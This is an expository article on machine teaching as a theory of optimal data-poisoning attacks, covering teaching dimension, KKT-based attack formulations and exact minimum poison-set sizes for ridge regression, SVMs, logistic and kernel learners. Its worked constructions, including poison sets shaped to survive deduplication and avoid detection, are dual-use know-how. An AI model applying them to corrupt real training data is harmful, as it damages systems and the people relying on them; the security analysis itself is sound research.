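# Machine teaching as a framework for optimal training-set attacks

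## Data poisoning seen as a teaching problem

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. For a spam filter, a training program takes emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and computes the numbers, or parameters, that the filter uses to sort new mail. In a training-set attack, also known as data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples, but not the training program, so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, had in mind cars, wearable devices and robots that keep learning while in use, because an attacker who can't access their code may still find it easy to feed them data.

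Another family of attacks targets a model that has already been trained, without changing its training data. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign may cause an image classifier to label it a yield sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion and places it at the deployment stage, whereas in data poisoning the adversary inserts or modifies samples at the training stage. An evasion attacker treats the model as a fixed function and looks for a small change to one input, while a poisoner has to work out how changing the data will change the model through training. For this reason, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) rates poisoning as the harder problem to solve.

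Machine teaching is the problem of finding the best training set for a known learning algorithm and a chosen result. (The name also refers to the practice of experts building models interactively, as in *Machine Teaching* by Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017).) A teacher who knows how a student learns and what the student should end up with can choose examples to produce that result. An attacker who poisons data can be treated as a malicious teacher, and the poisoned data set as the examples they choose. The threat can then be measured by the smallest change the attacker has to make to obtain a given model.

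### Learners, targets and teaching sets

The learner A is the training algorithm, which maps a data set D to a model θ̂ = A(D). D is a list of pairs (x, y), where x holds an item's features and y is the label or number to predict. The target model θ⋆ is the one that the teacher, or attacker, wants the learner to produce. A teaching set is any D for which A(D) is exactly θ⋆. It need not look like a random sample, and it may repeat examples. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presented the task as the inverse of machine learning, in which the teacher starts from θ⋆ and chooses the best of the data sets that A maps to it. If "best" means smallest, the size of that set is the teaching dimension of θ⋆ for the learner A.

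Goldman and Kearns introduced the teaching dimension in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a 1992 report that became a journal article in 1995. They defined it for learners that must find one hypothesis in a known collection. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the idea with threshold classifiers on the integers from 1 to 10. Each classifier labels a number negative if it is below the threshold θ and positive otherwise. There are eleven such classifiers, with θ running from 1 to 11. The learner keeps every classifier that agrees with the examples so far (the version space), and teaching succeeds when only the target remains.

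To teach θ = 9, the teacher shows 8 with a negative label and 9 with a positive one. The negative example rules out every threshold up to 8, and the positive example rules out 10 and 11. Both are needed because a single example consistent with θ = 9 can only rule out thresholds on one side of it. The same holds for every threshold from 2 to 10, so their teaching dimension is 2. The thresholds at the ends have alternatives on only one side, so their teaching dimension is 1. Labelling 1 positive leaves only θ = 1, and labelling 10 negative leaves only θ = 11.

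What drives the number is how the rivals differ from the target. Goldman and Kearns give a collection that looks no more complicated and is far harder to teach. Over the same ten integers it would hold one classifier that labels everything positive, plus ten others that each make a single exception. That again makes eleven classifiers, but to teach the all-positive one the teacher has to show all ten integers, since each example eliminates just one rival. This is as bad as it gets for eleven hypotheses. Each of the other ten takes one example, its exception, so with the all-positive classifier gone the whole collection becomes easy. (Goldman and Kearns attach the term "teaching dimension" to the collection and take the hardest target in it; Liu and Zhu attach it to the single target, which is the more useful convention for an attacker with one model in mind.)

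Goldman and Kearns also required a teaching set to work on any learner that stays consistent with the examples, so their teacher does not need to know which algorithm the learner runs. The requirement was meant to prevent collusion. Without it, teacher and learner could number the hypotheses in advance and agree that showing the seventh item, whatever its label, means hypothesis seven. Data poisoning does not need this rule, because the victim has no agreement with the attacker and runs an ordinary algorithm that treats the data as ordinary examples. The attacker can therefore exploit the details of that algorithm.

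They are indispensable once the hypotheses form a continuum. If the threshold can be any real number, then after any finite training set, every threshold between the largest negative item and the smallest positive item still fits. The version-space learner therefore never narrows the possibilities to one, and the teaching dimension is infinite for every target. Teaching is still possible in practice. Zhu, Singla and colleagues calculate that a learner on the unit interval needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate a threshold to within 0.001, or about 10 if it can choose its own questions. A teacher needs 2, placed just either side of the threshold, whatever the precision.

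The teaching dimension is infinite because the task requires an exact result from a learner that never picks one hypothesis. A support vector machine in its simplest form, which tolerates no training errors, picks a single boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Given one negative and one positive example at equal distances from θ⋆, it returns their midpoint, θ⋆. The teaching dimension falls from infinity to 2, though the target and the set of hypotheses are unchanged.

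Most practical learners pick their model by optimization, and many of them follow one recipe, regularized loss minimization:

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ·θ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ·θ is the model's score for example i, a weighted sum of its features, and the loss ℓ measures how badly that score fits the label yᵢ. The last term, the regularizer, charges for large parameters, at a rate set by the regularization strength λ. Three standard learners differ only in the loss:

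| Learner | What it predicts | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | a number | ½(x·θ − y)² |
| Logistic regression | the probability of a class, y = ±1 | log(1 + exp(−y x·θ)) |
| Support vector machine | a class, y = ±1 | max(1 − y x·θ, 0) |

Ridge regression uses the squared loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the true value in either direction. The loss in logistic regression is large when the score has the wrong sign and small when it has the right one, and it keeps shrinking as a correct score grows. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero for every example that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin. With no data, each of these learners returns θ = 0, because only the regularizer is left. The data must move the model from there to the target, and Liu and Zhu proved that a finite teaching set can do this for all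 three learners.

### The attack as an optimization problem

A teaching set built from nothing suits a teacher who controls the whole lesson. A poisoner usually finds clean data D₀ already in place and wants to alter it as little as possible. Mei and Zhu put the attacker's choice like this:

minimize R(θ̂) + ρ E(D, D₀) over all D in the allowed collection 𝒟, subject to θ̂ = A(D)

R is the attacker risk, which measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants; the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² is a common choice. E is the attacker effort, which measures how much the poisoned data D differ from D₀. It might count the altered examples or sum the squared changes to their features. The weight ρ sets the trade-off between risk and effort. (Mei and Zhu also write this weight as λ; a separate letter here distinguishes it from the learner's.) The collection 𝒟 encodes hard limits that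 no amount of effort can overcome. For example, an attacker may be able to alter at most B examples, or to edit features but not labels. The final constraint means that the attacker can change the model only through the data.

Teaching dimension is the special case in which there is no clean data, the effort is the number of examples, and the risk is zero at the target and infinite everywhere else. The minimum is then the size of the smallest teaching set. Zhu, Singla and colleagues also write the problem in two constrained forms, where the teacher either minimizes the effort needed to get within a given distance of the goal or gets as close as a fixed limit on effort allows. Choosing among these forms is mostly a matter of convenience, unlike choosing the effort function E.

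*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses the task of teaching a threshold on a continuum to show how the best teaching set depends on the definition of effort. If effort depends only on the number of examples, the best pair is as close to the target threshold θ⋆ as possible. Suppose instead that the learner has trouble telling similar items apart, so that effort equals c divided by the distance between the two examples. The teacher must then trade precision against effort, and the best distance is c.

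The best teaching set is sometimes empty. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to decide which of two bell curves, centred at −¼ and +¼, produced the data, and at first considers them equally likely. The teacher wants it to believe in the left one and can show it numbers between −1 and 1, each of which adds c to the teacher's effort. The best numbers to show are copies of −1, and the formula gives two copies at c = 0.1 but none at c = 0.5, because the shift in belief is then not worth the effort. An attacker who weighs effort against gain can likewise decide to change nothing, and a defender who makes each change harder makes that decision more likely.

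So far the attacker has wanted a specific model, but some attackers may only want the model to perform badly. NIST classifies this as an availability attack and distinguishes it from targeted poisoning, which aims at the predictions for a few chosen inputs. Mei and Zhu's formula covers both, since R can be any function of the learned model. For an availability attack, R could be the model's accuracy on a test set, which the attacker wants to be low. For a targeted attack meant to produce one wrong answer, R could be zero if the model gives that answer and infinite if it doesn't.

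An attacker who wants the learner to reach a particular target model can look for the least effort that gets there. If the aim is instead to push the learner away from the clean model, there is no such end point, because more damage is always better, and an attack can be optimal only for a given budget or value of ρ. The two aims also differ in how easily the attack is noticed. Mei and Zhu's attacker is trying to avoid detection and so wants a model that resembles the original in everything except the intended change, since a plainly worse model gives someone a reason to check the data.

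### Replacing training with an equation

Checking the constraint θ̂ = A(D) takes a whole training run, because A(D) is itself the solution of a minimization problem. This makes the attacker's problem bilevel, meaning that one of its constraints contains another optimization problem. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them is unlikely to exist. Even in the finite setting of Goldman and Kearns, finding the smallest teaching set amounts to the set-cover problem, which is also NP-hard. A naive attacker would have to repeatedly propose a data set, train a model on it and check the result.

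For a large class of learners there is a shortcut. At the minimum of a smooth function the slope is zero in every direction, so the trained model must satisfy

Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ·θ̂, yᵢ) + λθ̂ = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Each example pushes the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, and the regularizer pushes them back toward zero. At the trained model the pushes cancel. This is the learner's optimality condition. If the learner also has constraints on its parameters, further equations join it, and the whole set goes by the name of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions. The hinge loss has a corner at which the slope jumps; there, any slope between the values on the two sides may take the gradient's place, and the condition asks that some such choice bring the sum to zero.

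When a learner's training objective is convex, every point where its slope is zero is a minimizer. The minimizer is also unique if λ is above zero and the regularizer acts on all parameters, as in the recipe above. For the three learners in the table, training therefore returns θ̂ exactly when θ̂ satisfies the equation, so the attacker can replace the inner optimization with the equation. This leaves an ordinary constrained problem in D and θ. Neural networks generally have objectives that are not convex. Such an objective can have several valleys, with zero slope at the bottom of each one and at the passes between them, so the equation no longer singles out the trained model.

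Mei and Zhu made the substitution for convex learners whose data the attacker can vary continuously. They left label flips, which are discrete changes, to future work. From the same equation they computed the implicit gradient, the rate at which the trained model changes as a training example changes, so that the attacker can improve the poisoned data step by step. The resulting problem may not be convex in D, though, so the search may stop at an attack that isn't optimal.

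An attacker who wants to reach θ⋆ exactly can substitute it into the equation and solve for the data. For ridge regression with a single feature and one training example, the condition is x(xθ̂ − y) + λθ̂ = 0. With target slope 1, λ = 1 and x = 1, it gives y = 2. The attacker has to place the example above the target line, which passes through (1, 1), because the regularizer shrinks the estimate. An example at (1, 1) would teach a slope of only ½.

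### What the attacker has to know

That calculation works only if the learner's λ is 1. Zhu, Singla and colleagues consider the same example, x = 1 and y = 2, with a learner whose λ is 2. That learner returns a slope of ⅔, a third short of the attack's target. Zhu, Liu and Lopes point out in *No Learner Left Behind* that no finite training set makes two ridge regressions with different λ both learn the same nonzero target exactly. With one feature, the estimate is Σxy / (λ + Σx²), so two such learners given the same data have the same numerator but different denominators, and their estimates can be equal only if both are zero.

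A teacher who is unsure about the learner therefore needs more examples, and Zhu, Liu and Lopes worked out how many more when a small error is acceptable. Suppose the inputs can be no larger than 1 in absolute value, the target slope is 1, and an error of 0.1 is tolerable. If λ may lie anywhere between 1 and 2, their formula gives four examples, whereas one would be enough if λ were known. The extra examples make Σx² large enough that the differences in λ matter little. An attacker can also try to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by giving the learner some data and checking its predictions, or can treat the learner as a black box and search by trial and error.

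Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which NIST calls a white-box attack, and concede in a footnote that this is "a strong assumption". For someone assessing a system's security, the assumption is conservative, because an attack with less knowledge but the same aim and means requires at least as much effort as the optimal full-knowledge attack. This lower bound holds only for the true optimum. An attack found by numerical search shows how much effort is sufficient, but another attack may take less.

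### From lessons to attacks

Zhu's 2013 paper extended the teaching dimension of Goldman and Kearns to learners that reason with probabilities, to arbitrary loss functions and to a general notion of effort. It already minimized the sum of loss and effort that Mei and Zhu later used. In the introduction, Zhu lists misleading a machine with poisonous examples among the uses of the theory, and writes that optimal teaching "quantifies the power and limits of such adversaries". The paper's algorithm, however, covered only Bayesian learners built on a mathematically convenient family of distributions.

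Meanwhile, research on poisoning had relied mostly on heuristics. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had attacked support vector machines by greedily changing one data point at a time. Mei and Zhu added a single statement of the problem and a way to solve it for many learners, using the optimality condition. They presented this work at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2015. At the same meeting, Zhu gave the talk on machine teaching as an inverse problem, with human students as the main application. The talk won a prize for visionary ideas (Wright, 2015, *Great Innovative Idea*). Its closing slide still listed data poisoning among the open problems.

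Within months, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) covered a family of NP-hard attacks for which a simple greedy search comes with a guarantee. The same year, Mei and Zhu also applied the teaching framework to topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into themes. They call the design of defences their ultimate goal. As a modest first defence, they suggest working out which examples an optimal attacker would alter and having human analysts check those.

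## How many examples force a linear model to a chosen setting

The attacker's problem is simplest when there is no clean data. The teacher then writes the whole training set, using any inputs and labels, and wants as few examples as possible. Liu and Zhu solved this version for ridge regression, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression in a December 2015 preprint, published as a journal article in 2016. Their learner receives all the examples at once, which *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023) classifies as batch teaching. In iterative teaching, the teacher picks each example based on the learner's current state.

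All three learners score an input x by a weighted sum x·θ. Many practical versions add a constant b, the bias term, so that the score becomes x·w + b, where w holds the weights. The regularizer then usually applies to w only. The teacher may want the learner to end up with exact parameter values. With a classifier, it may be enough to teach the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the score is zero and the predicted class changes. The smallest teaching sets have these sizes:

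| Goal | Bias term | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | no | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ⋆‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ⋆‖² / 0.2785⌉ |
| Exact parameters | yes | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w⋆‖² / 2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w⋆‖² / (2 × 0.2785)⌉ |
| Decision boundary only | no | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary only | yes | – | 2 | 2 |

Here ‖θ⋆‖² is the sum of the squared target parameters, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. All the counts are for nonzero target weights, because a learner without a bias term returns θ = 0 when given no data. For logistic regression with a bias term, the true count may be one lower than the table's. Ridge regression predicts a number, so it has no decision boundary to teach.

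If λ = 1 and the target is θ⋆ = (2, 1), then ‖θ⋆‖² = 4 + 1 = 5. Without a bias term, ridge regression needs 1 example, the SVM needs 5, and logistic regression needs 18.

### What one example can contribute

These numbers come from the optimality condition, which says that the pushes of the examples and the pull of the regularizer cancel at the trained model. For a classifier, let m = y x·θ⋆ be the margin of an example under the target model. It is positive when the target model classifies the example correctly. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, which is the strength of the example's push. The learner returns θ⋆ only if

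Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ xᵢ = λθ⋆

Both sides are vectors. Taking the inner product of each with θ⋆ keeps the part that lies along the target and drops everything perpendicular to it:

Σᵢ gᵢ mᵢ = λ‖θ⋆‖²

Each example contributes g times m, and these contributions must add up to λ‖θ⋆‖², which is twice the regularizer's penalty on the target. If no example can contribute more than c, the teacher needs at least λ‖θ⋆‖²/c examples.

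With the hinge loss, g is 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. At exactly 1, where the loss has its corner, g can take any value from 0 to 1. The product of g and m is therefore at most 1, so the SVM needs at least λ‖θ⋆‖² examples. Moving an example farther from the boundary increases its contribution only up to a margin of 1, beyond which the example has no effect.

In logistic regression g = 1/(1 + eᵐ), so an example with margin t contributes t/(1 + eᵗ). Moving an example farther from the boundary increases its length along the target but reduces g. The contribution is largest where its derivative is zero, which gives 1 + eᵗ = teᵗ, or (t − 1)eᵗ = 1. The solution is t ≈ 1.2785. Substituting the first form of the equation into the contribution gives 1/eᵗ, which equals t − 1 by the second form, so the maximum is about 0.2785. (Liu and Zhu write it as W(1/e), where the Lambert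 function W is the inverse of weʷ.) The most useful example is one that the target model already classifies correctly, with a probability of about 78%. Since each example contributes at most 0.2785, logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many examples as the SVM.

This bound does not apply to ridge regression, because its labels can be any number. An example whose score under the target is s contributes (y − s)s, which the teacher can make as large as necessary by raising y. Ridge regression loses this advantage when labels are restricted, a case Liu and Zhu's argument also covers. If no label may exceed 1 in absolute value, the contribution is at most ¼, reached when y = 1 and s = ½, and the bound becomes 4λ‖θ⋆‖². For the target (2, 1), that means at least 20 examples, more than logistic regression needs.

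### Teaching sets that reach the bound

Liu and Zhu showed that the bounds are exact by constructing teaching sets of the same size. They placed every example along the direction of the target and chose the examples' lengths so that their combined contributions produce the target.

For ridge regression, the single example is x = aθ⋆ with the label y = (λ + ‖x‖²)/a, where a can be any nonzero number. If θ⋆ = (2, 1), λ = 1 and a = 1, then x = (2, 1) and y = 6. The target model predicts 5 for this input, so the error is 5 − 6 = −1. The example contributes −1 × (2, 1) to the optimality condition and the regularizer contributes 1 × (2, 1), which add up to zero.

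The label exceeds the target's prediction by λ/a, just enough to offset the shrinkage. Larger inputs make this difference small relative to the label. With a = 10, the example is x = (20, 10) and y = 50.1, where the target predicts 50, so a teacher who can use large inputs needs to alter the label only slightly.

For the SVM, the set consists of n = ⌈λ‖θ⋆‖²⌉ copies of λθ⋆/n, all labelled +1. Here, that is five copies of (0.4, 0.2). Each has a score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, which is at the corner of the hinge, where g may be 1. With g = 1, the five copies sum to (2, 1), which equals λθ⋆, so the condition holds. With only four copies, the learner would learn (1.6, 0.8).

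Logistic regression needs 18 examples, since 5/0.2785 ≈ 17.96. Each must contribute 5/18 ≈ 0.278, which a margin of 1.2 gives. The set is therefore 18 copies of roughly (0.48, 0.24), labelled +1.

An attacker who doesn't know λ can still design the SVM's teaching set from an upper limit on it. If λ is really 0.5, the five copies still teach (2, 1), because at the corner g can drop from 1 to 0.5 and the sum still balances. An upper limit is not enough for ridge regression, as Zhu, Liu and Lopes showed.

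Regularization increases the number of examples needed to teach the two classifiers. At λ = 10, the SVM needs 50 examples and logistic regression needs 180. Doubling the target's parameters quadruples the total the examples must supply. Ridge regression still needs one example, but at a = 1 that example's label rises from 6 to 15, a change that an effort function would not reflect if it only counted examples.

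The number of input features, d, does not appear in the table. By contrast, the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a collection of classifiers is, equals d + 1 for linear classifiers with a bias term. Liu and Zhu explain the difference geometrically: in any number of dimensions, two points specify a boundary, the plane halfway between them. A filter with a million features therefore needs no more training examples than one with two if the targets have the same ‖θ⋆‖², but a target with many sizeable weights has a larger norm.

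This independence from d relies on the regularizer. Liu and Zhu also show that the teacher needs at least one example for each direction in parameter space that the regularizer leaves free, plus one more if the regularizer penalizes the target. With no regularizer, all d directions are free, so the teacher needs at least d examples. Regularizing all the parameters, even with a tiny λ, lowers this bound to 1. Ridge regression with a bias term needs two examples because the regularizer leaves the bias direction free.

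The number of examples needed also depends on how long the teacher's inputs can be. The five SVM examples have a modest length of 0.45. If the learner rejects inputs longer than 0.1, each example contributes at most 0.1 × ‖θ⋆‖, or about 0.22, and the teacher needs 23 copies. Similar limits apply in practice whenever the features have a fixed range.

### Bias terms and decision boundaries

A bias term b adds a second optimality condition. The regularizer doesn't act on b, so the positive examples' total effect on it must exactly cancel that of the negative examples. Liu and Zhu's teaching sets for the two classifiers consist of copies of one positive point and an equal number of copies of one negative point, placed symmetrically about the target boundary.

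Three copies of (2, 0) labelled +1 and three of (1.2, −0.4) labelled −1 are enough to force an SVM to the target weights (2, 1) and b = −3. The target model gives the two points scores of +1 and −1, and the points differ by (0.8, 0.4). With g = 5/6 for all six examples, the pushes on the weights sum to 3 × 5/6 × (0.8, 0.4) = (2, 1), and the pushes on b cancel.

Liu and Zhu's lower bound for this case is 5, and they left open whether the sixth example is necessary, though they suspected that the gap was "a technicality". For the SVM, the sixth example is necessary because the values of g must have the same sum in both classes. With five examples, one class has at most two, so its sum is at most 2. The other class must have the same sum, so the total is at most 4, but the target requires 5. The count of 2⌈λ‖w⋆‖²/2⌉ is therefore exact. This argument does not apply to logistic regression, where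 g varies smoothly and a class with fewer examples can compensate with smaller margins. For this target, however, Liu and Zhu's lower and upper bounds for logistic regression are both 18.

Teaching only the boundary takes far fewer examples. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's parameters by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the teacher can scale the target down until its norm is small enough for the minimum number of examples to suffice. One example, (0.8, 0.4) labelled +1, makes the SVM learn the parameters (0.8, 0.4), which give the same boundary as (2, 1).

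The teacher has to accept smaller scores. For logistic regression to learn the boundary from a single example, the target must be scaled to at most 0.236 times the original. At that scale, the model assigns the input (2, 1) a probability of about 76% for the positive class instead of 99%. This matters if the victim acts on the probabilities, for example by deleting only emails that are almost certainly spam. An attacker who cares only about the predicted classes needs just one or two examples however large λ is, as long as the training set contains no clean data that also influence the parameters.

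### Unnatural data and secret codes

Five identical points look nothing like ordinary data. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that a teaching set "can look unusual" and note that a teacher could add a requirement of diversity, which they don't pursue. Some diversity is free, though. The optimality condition restricts only the sum of the pushes, so the parts of the inputs perpendicular to the target may vary as long as they cancel. These five points, all labelled +1, also teach the SVM the target (2, 1):

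(0.2, 0.6), (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0), (0.6, −0.2)

Each example has a score of exactly 1, and together they sum to (2, 1). Without a bias term, the teacher can also negate any example's features and flip its label, so the set can contain both classes. A filter that deletes duplicates would reduce the original set to one point but leave this set intact.

Stricter requirements, such as that every example look like a real email, can raise the number of examples needed but never lower it. The teaching dimension is therefore still a lower bound when the examples must look natural, but it is a poor estimate of how many a careful attacker would submit.

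The counts would mean little if the teacher and the learner could agree on a code, which is the collusion that Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent. In 1996 Goldman and Mathias proposed another criterion to rule this out. The teaching set must be consistent with the target, and adding further examples consistent with the target must not change what the learner learns. Ridge regression fails the first requirement because the label in the example above is 6, while the target predicts 5.

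Liu and Zhu write in the journal version that ridge regression also fails the second part, but this is doubtful. If the target fits an added example perfectly, the example's squared error has zero gradient at θ⋆, so adding it doesn't change the learned model. Logistic regression is a better illustration, because the gradient of its loss is never zero and every added example changes the model, even if the label is right. Either way, the criterion excludes standard algorithms that nobody would suspect of using a code.

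Liu and Zhu propose a different view. The learner's algorithm is public and fixed, and the teacher simply looks for the smallest training set that makes this algorithm return the target. That leaves no room for an agreement, and the question becomes which algorithms to accept as learners. They compare several on Goldman and Kearns's hard collection with the labels reversed, so that one classifier labels every item negative and each of the others makes a single exception. With ten items, the number of examples needed to teach the all-negative classifier depends on the learner:

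- The version-space learner needs all ten, as before.
- A learner due to Balbach needs two. One example is enough to teach any of the exceptions, so this learner takes two negative examples as a hint that there is no exception.
- A learner due to Zilles and colleagues needs one. A teacher with an exception to teach would have shown it, so a single negative example already implies the all-negative classifier.

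Liu and Zhu then add two learners that plainly use codes. One uses the item-numbering code from the earlier example of collusion, and the other counts the examples and ignores their content. Both are well-defined functions from training sets to hypotheses, and Liu and Zhu concede that they have no formal reason to exclude them under their view. This matters little for data poisoning, because the victim has no agreement with the attacker. Research on collusion continues, and *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) reports that a scheme called non-clashing teaching is optimal among batch models that satisfy the Goldman–Mathias criterion.

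### Kernel learners

A linear boundary in the original inputs is often too simple, so a kernel learner maps each input x to a longer list of features Φ(x) and fits a linear model to those features. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and the learner can compute it without writing out either list. The polynomial kernel (x·x′)ᵏ corresponds to all products of k input coordinates, which gives 220 features for 10 coordinates and k = 3. The Gaussian kernel, which decreases as the distance between x and x′ grows, corresponds to infinitely many features.

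The teacher still chooses the input x rather than its feature vector Φ(x), which complicates the recipe for linear learners. The recipe places an example along the target, but this may be impossible because most feature vectors don't correspond to any input.

*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner with no regularizer. The perceptron's loss is zero as soon as an example's score has the right sign, with no margin required. Many models can therefore fit the data equally well, and the teacher has to rule out all of them except positive multiples of the target.

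Forcing a linear model to a chosen setting takes on the order of d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. Kumar and colleagues teach a three-dimensional target with four examples. Two are perpendicular vectors lying in the target boundary, and the third is minus their sum. All three have positive labels, so a model has zero loss only if none of their scores is negative. But the scores always sum to zero, so each must be zero, and the model's boundary must pass through all three points. The fourth example fixes which side is positive. The only models with zero loss are then positive multiples of the target and the zero model, which has no boundary.

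The same idea works for a polynomial kernel, with the number of features in place of d, provided the target boundary contains enough points with linearly independent feature vectors. Some targets lack these points. For example, the quadratic x₁² + x₂² is positive everywhere except at the origin, so its boundary is a single point. Kumar and colleagues prove that without enough independent boundary points, no consistently labelled set teaches the target exactly, and that when the kernel's degree is even, some targets can't be approximated either.

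With the Gaussian kernel, exact teaching would take infinitely many examples in general. Kumar and colleagues therefore accept any model whose expected loss is within ε of the target's. The kernel can be written as a sum of polynomial terms of every degree. Cutting the sum off at a degree of about log²(1/ε) leaves a finite number of features, and the teacher can proceed as before. The number of examples needed is then at most d raised to a power of order log²(1/ε), under assumptions that include bounded inputs and a bounded solution.

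Qian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners*, asked whether a regularizer would reduce these numbers. Their analysis uses the representer theorem, which implies that a regularized kernel learner's model after training on n examples is a weighted sum of n functions K(xᵢ, ·), one for each training input. A target that requires at least m such terms therefore needs at least m examples, and with the squared loss m are enough.

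With λ = 1, kernel ridge regression exactly learns the quadratic that the perceptron's teacher could not handle, and it needs only two examples. The quadratic has two terms, one for the input (1, 0) and one for (0, 1), and the examples are those two inputs, each labeled 2. The quadratic equals 1 at both inputs, and the labels are higher to offset the regularizer, as in the linear case.

For regularized linear models, Qian and colleagues give a teaching dimension of 1, compared with the order of d for the unregularized perceptron. With the hinge loss, this holds only if regularization is weak relative to the target. Otherwise their formula gives λ‖θ⋆‖², rounded up, which agrees with Liu and Zhu's finding that regularization raises the count. The count is therefore lowest when λ is positive but small. It rises steadily as λ grows and jumps when the regularizer is removed.

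A regularizer does not make the Gaussian kernel exactly teachable, since some targets have infinitely many terms. But for approximate teaching, Qian and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε², which is far below Kumar and colleagues' bound when ε is small. The two bounds are not fully comparable, because the papers use different loss functions and Qian and colleagues include the regularizer in the quantity that has to be within ε. Both are also upper bounds, which a better construction might lower.

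In their experiments, the number of terms needed varied widely between data sets. The baseline was the average excess loss of models based on a random 5% of each data set. On MPG, a standard regression data set, 10 terms were enough to cut the excess loss to 20% of the baseline. Reaching 20% on Sonar, a classification task, took 149 terms. On Adult, a larger data set for which the baseline used 1% samples, 400 terms were not enough to reach 40%.

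Research on dataset distillation addresses nearly the same problem for a benign purpose, replacing a large training set with a small synthetic one that teaches the same model. Chen, Huang and Weng show in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* that one example per class is necessary and sufficient in many settings to match the original model's performance. This agrees with the single example needed for linear ridge regression. A model for k classes has k weight vectors, each a linear combination of the training inputs, so if the vectors are linearly independent, the training set must contain at least k examples.

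*On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) gives an approximate version, in which the size of the small set is nearly proportional to the effective degrees of freedom. This is the number of directions in which the data, rather than the regularizer, determine the model, and it falls as λ rises. With stronger regularization, distillation needs fewer examples, whereas an SVM becomes harder to force to a fixed target. In distillation, the target is the model the learner would have found from the full data, and that model becomes simpler as λ grows.

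## What clean data add to the price of an attack

An attacker rarely controls the whole training set. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that changing or deleting existing examples usually requires administrative access. Adding new ones may require only sending an email or publishing a web page. If the attacker can only add examples, the clean ones stay in the training set and pull the model toward parameters that fit them. The attacker has to offset this effect as well as that of the regularizer.

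### What the poison points have to cancel

Take logistic regression without a bias term. As before, an example's margin m is y x·θ⋆, and g = 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the strength of its push. The gradient of the clean objective at the target, with the regularizer included, is

G = λθ⋆ − Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ, summed over the clean examples

The learner returns θ⋆ exactly when the pushes of the poison points add up to this vector:

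Σ gⱼyⱼxⱼ = G, summed over the poison points

Without clean data, G is just λθ⋆, and the condition is the one that Liu and Zhu used. Taking the inner product with θ⋆ again turns the vectors into numbers. Each poison point contributes gⱼmⱼ, which can't exceed 0.2785, so

number of poison points ≥ G·θ⋆ / 0.2785

whenever G·θ⋆ is positive, which means that scaling the target up slightly would raise the clean objective. If inputs can be of any length, the bound rounded up to a whole number is also sufficient. The attacker can give the poison points whatever components perpendicular to the target are needed to cancel the rest of G, and these components don't change the margins.

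Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) published the condition and the threshold in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They state the threshold as a ratio of poisoned to clean data and omit the regularizer from their logistic example. The example below is a calculation from the formulas, not a published result.

Suppose there are 100 clean points, all at x = 1 with the label +1, and λ = 1. Trained on these alone, the learner gets a weight of about 3.36. The attacker wants a weight of exactly −1. At that weight, each clean point has a margin of −1 and pushes with strength 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731, so G·θ⋆ = 1 + 73.1 = 74.1. Dividing by 0.2785 gives 266.1, so the attacker needs 267 points. Placing them all at x = 1.19 with the label −1 meets the condition.

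If the learner rejects inputs larger than 1, the margin of a poison point can't exceed 1 either, and its contribution is at most 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269. The attacker then needs 276 points. The same calculation for other targets gives these minimum counts:

| Target weight | Inputs of any size | Inputs no larger than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative number | 1 | 101 |
| Exactly −0.1 | 19 | 111 |
| Exactly −0.5 | 113 | 167 |
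| Exactly −1 | 267 | 276 |
| Exactly −2 | 647 | 647 |

The first row is for an attacker who only wants the predictions reversed. The weight turns negative if the total push at θ = 0 is negative. Each example's push there is half its size, so the sizes of the poison points, all labelled −1, must add up to more than 100. A single point just over 100 in size is enough, but if each point's size is limited to 1, it takes 101 points. The lowest weight a single point can produce is only about −0.0056, at a size of about 230.

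A limit on input size therefore hinders the attacker most when the target weight is close to zero. The most useful margin is 1.28, which requires an input of size 12.8 when the weight is −0.1. When the weight is −2, an input of size 0.64 is enough, so the limit makes no difference.

The amount of clean data matters even more. Without any, the attacker would need 4 poison points to teach a weight of −1. With 100 clean points, the attacker would need 267, and with 1,000, 2,629. When there is no clean data, the poison points only have to offset the regularizer, which accounts for 1 of the 74.1 units they have to supply in the example.

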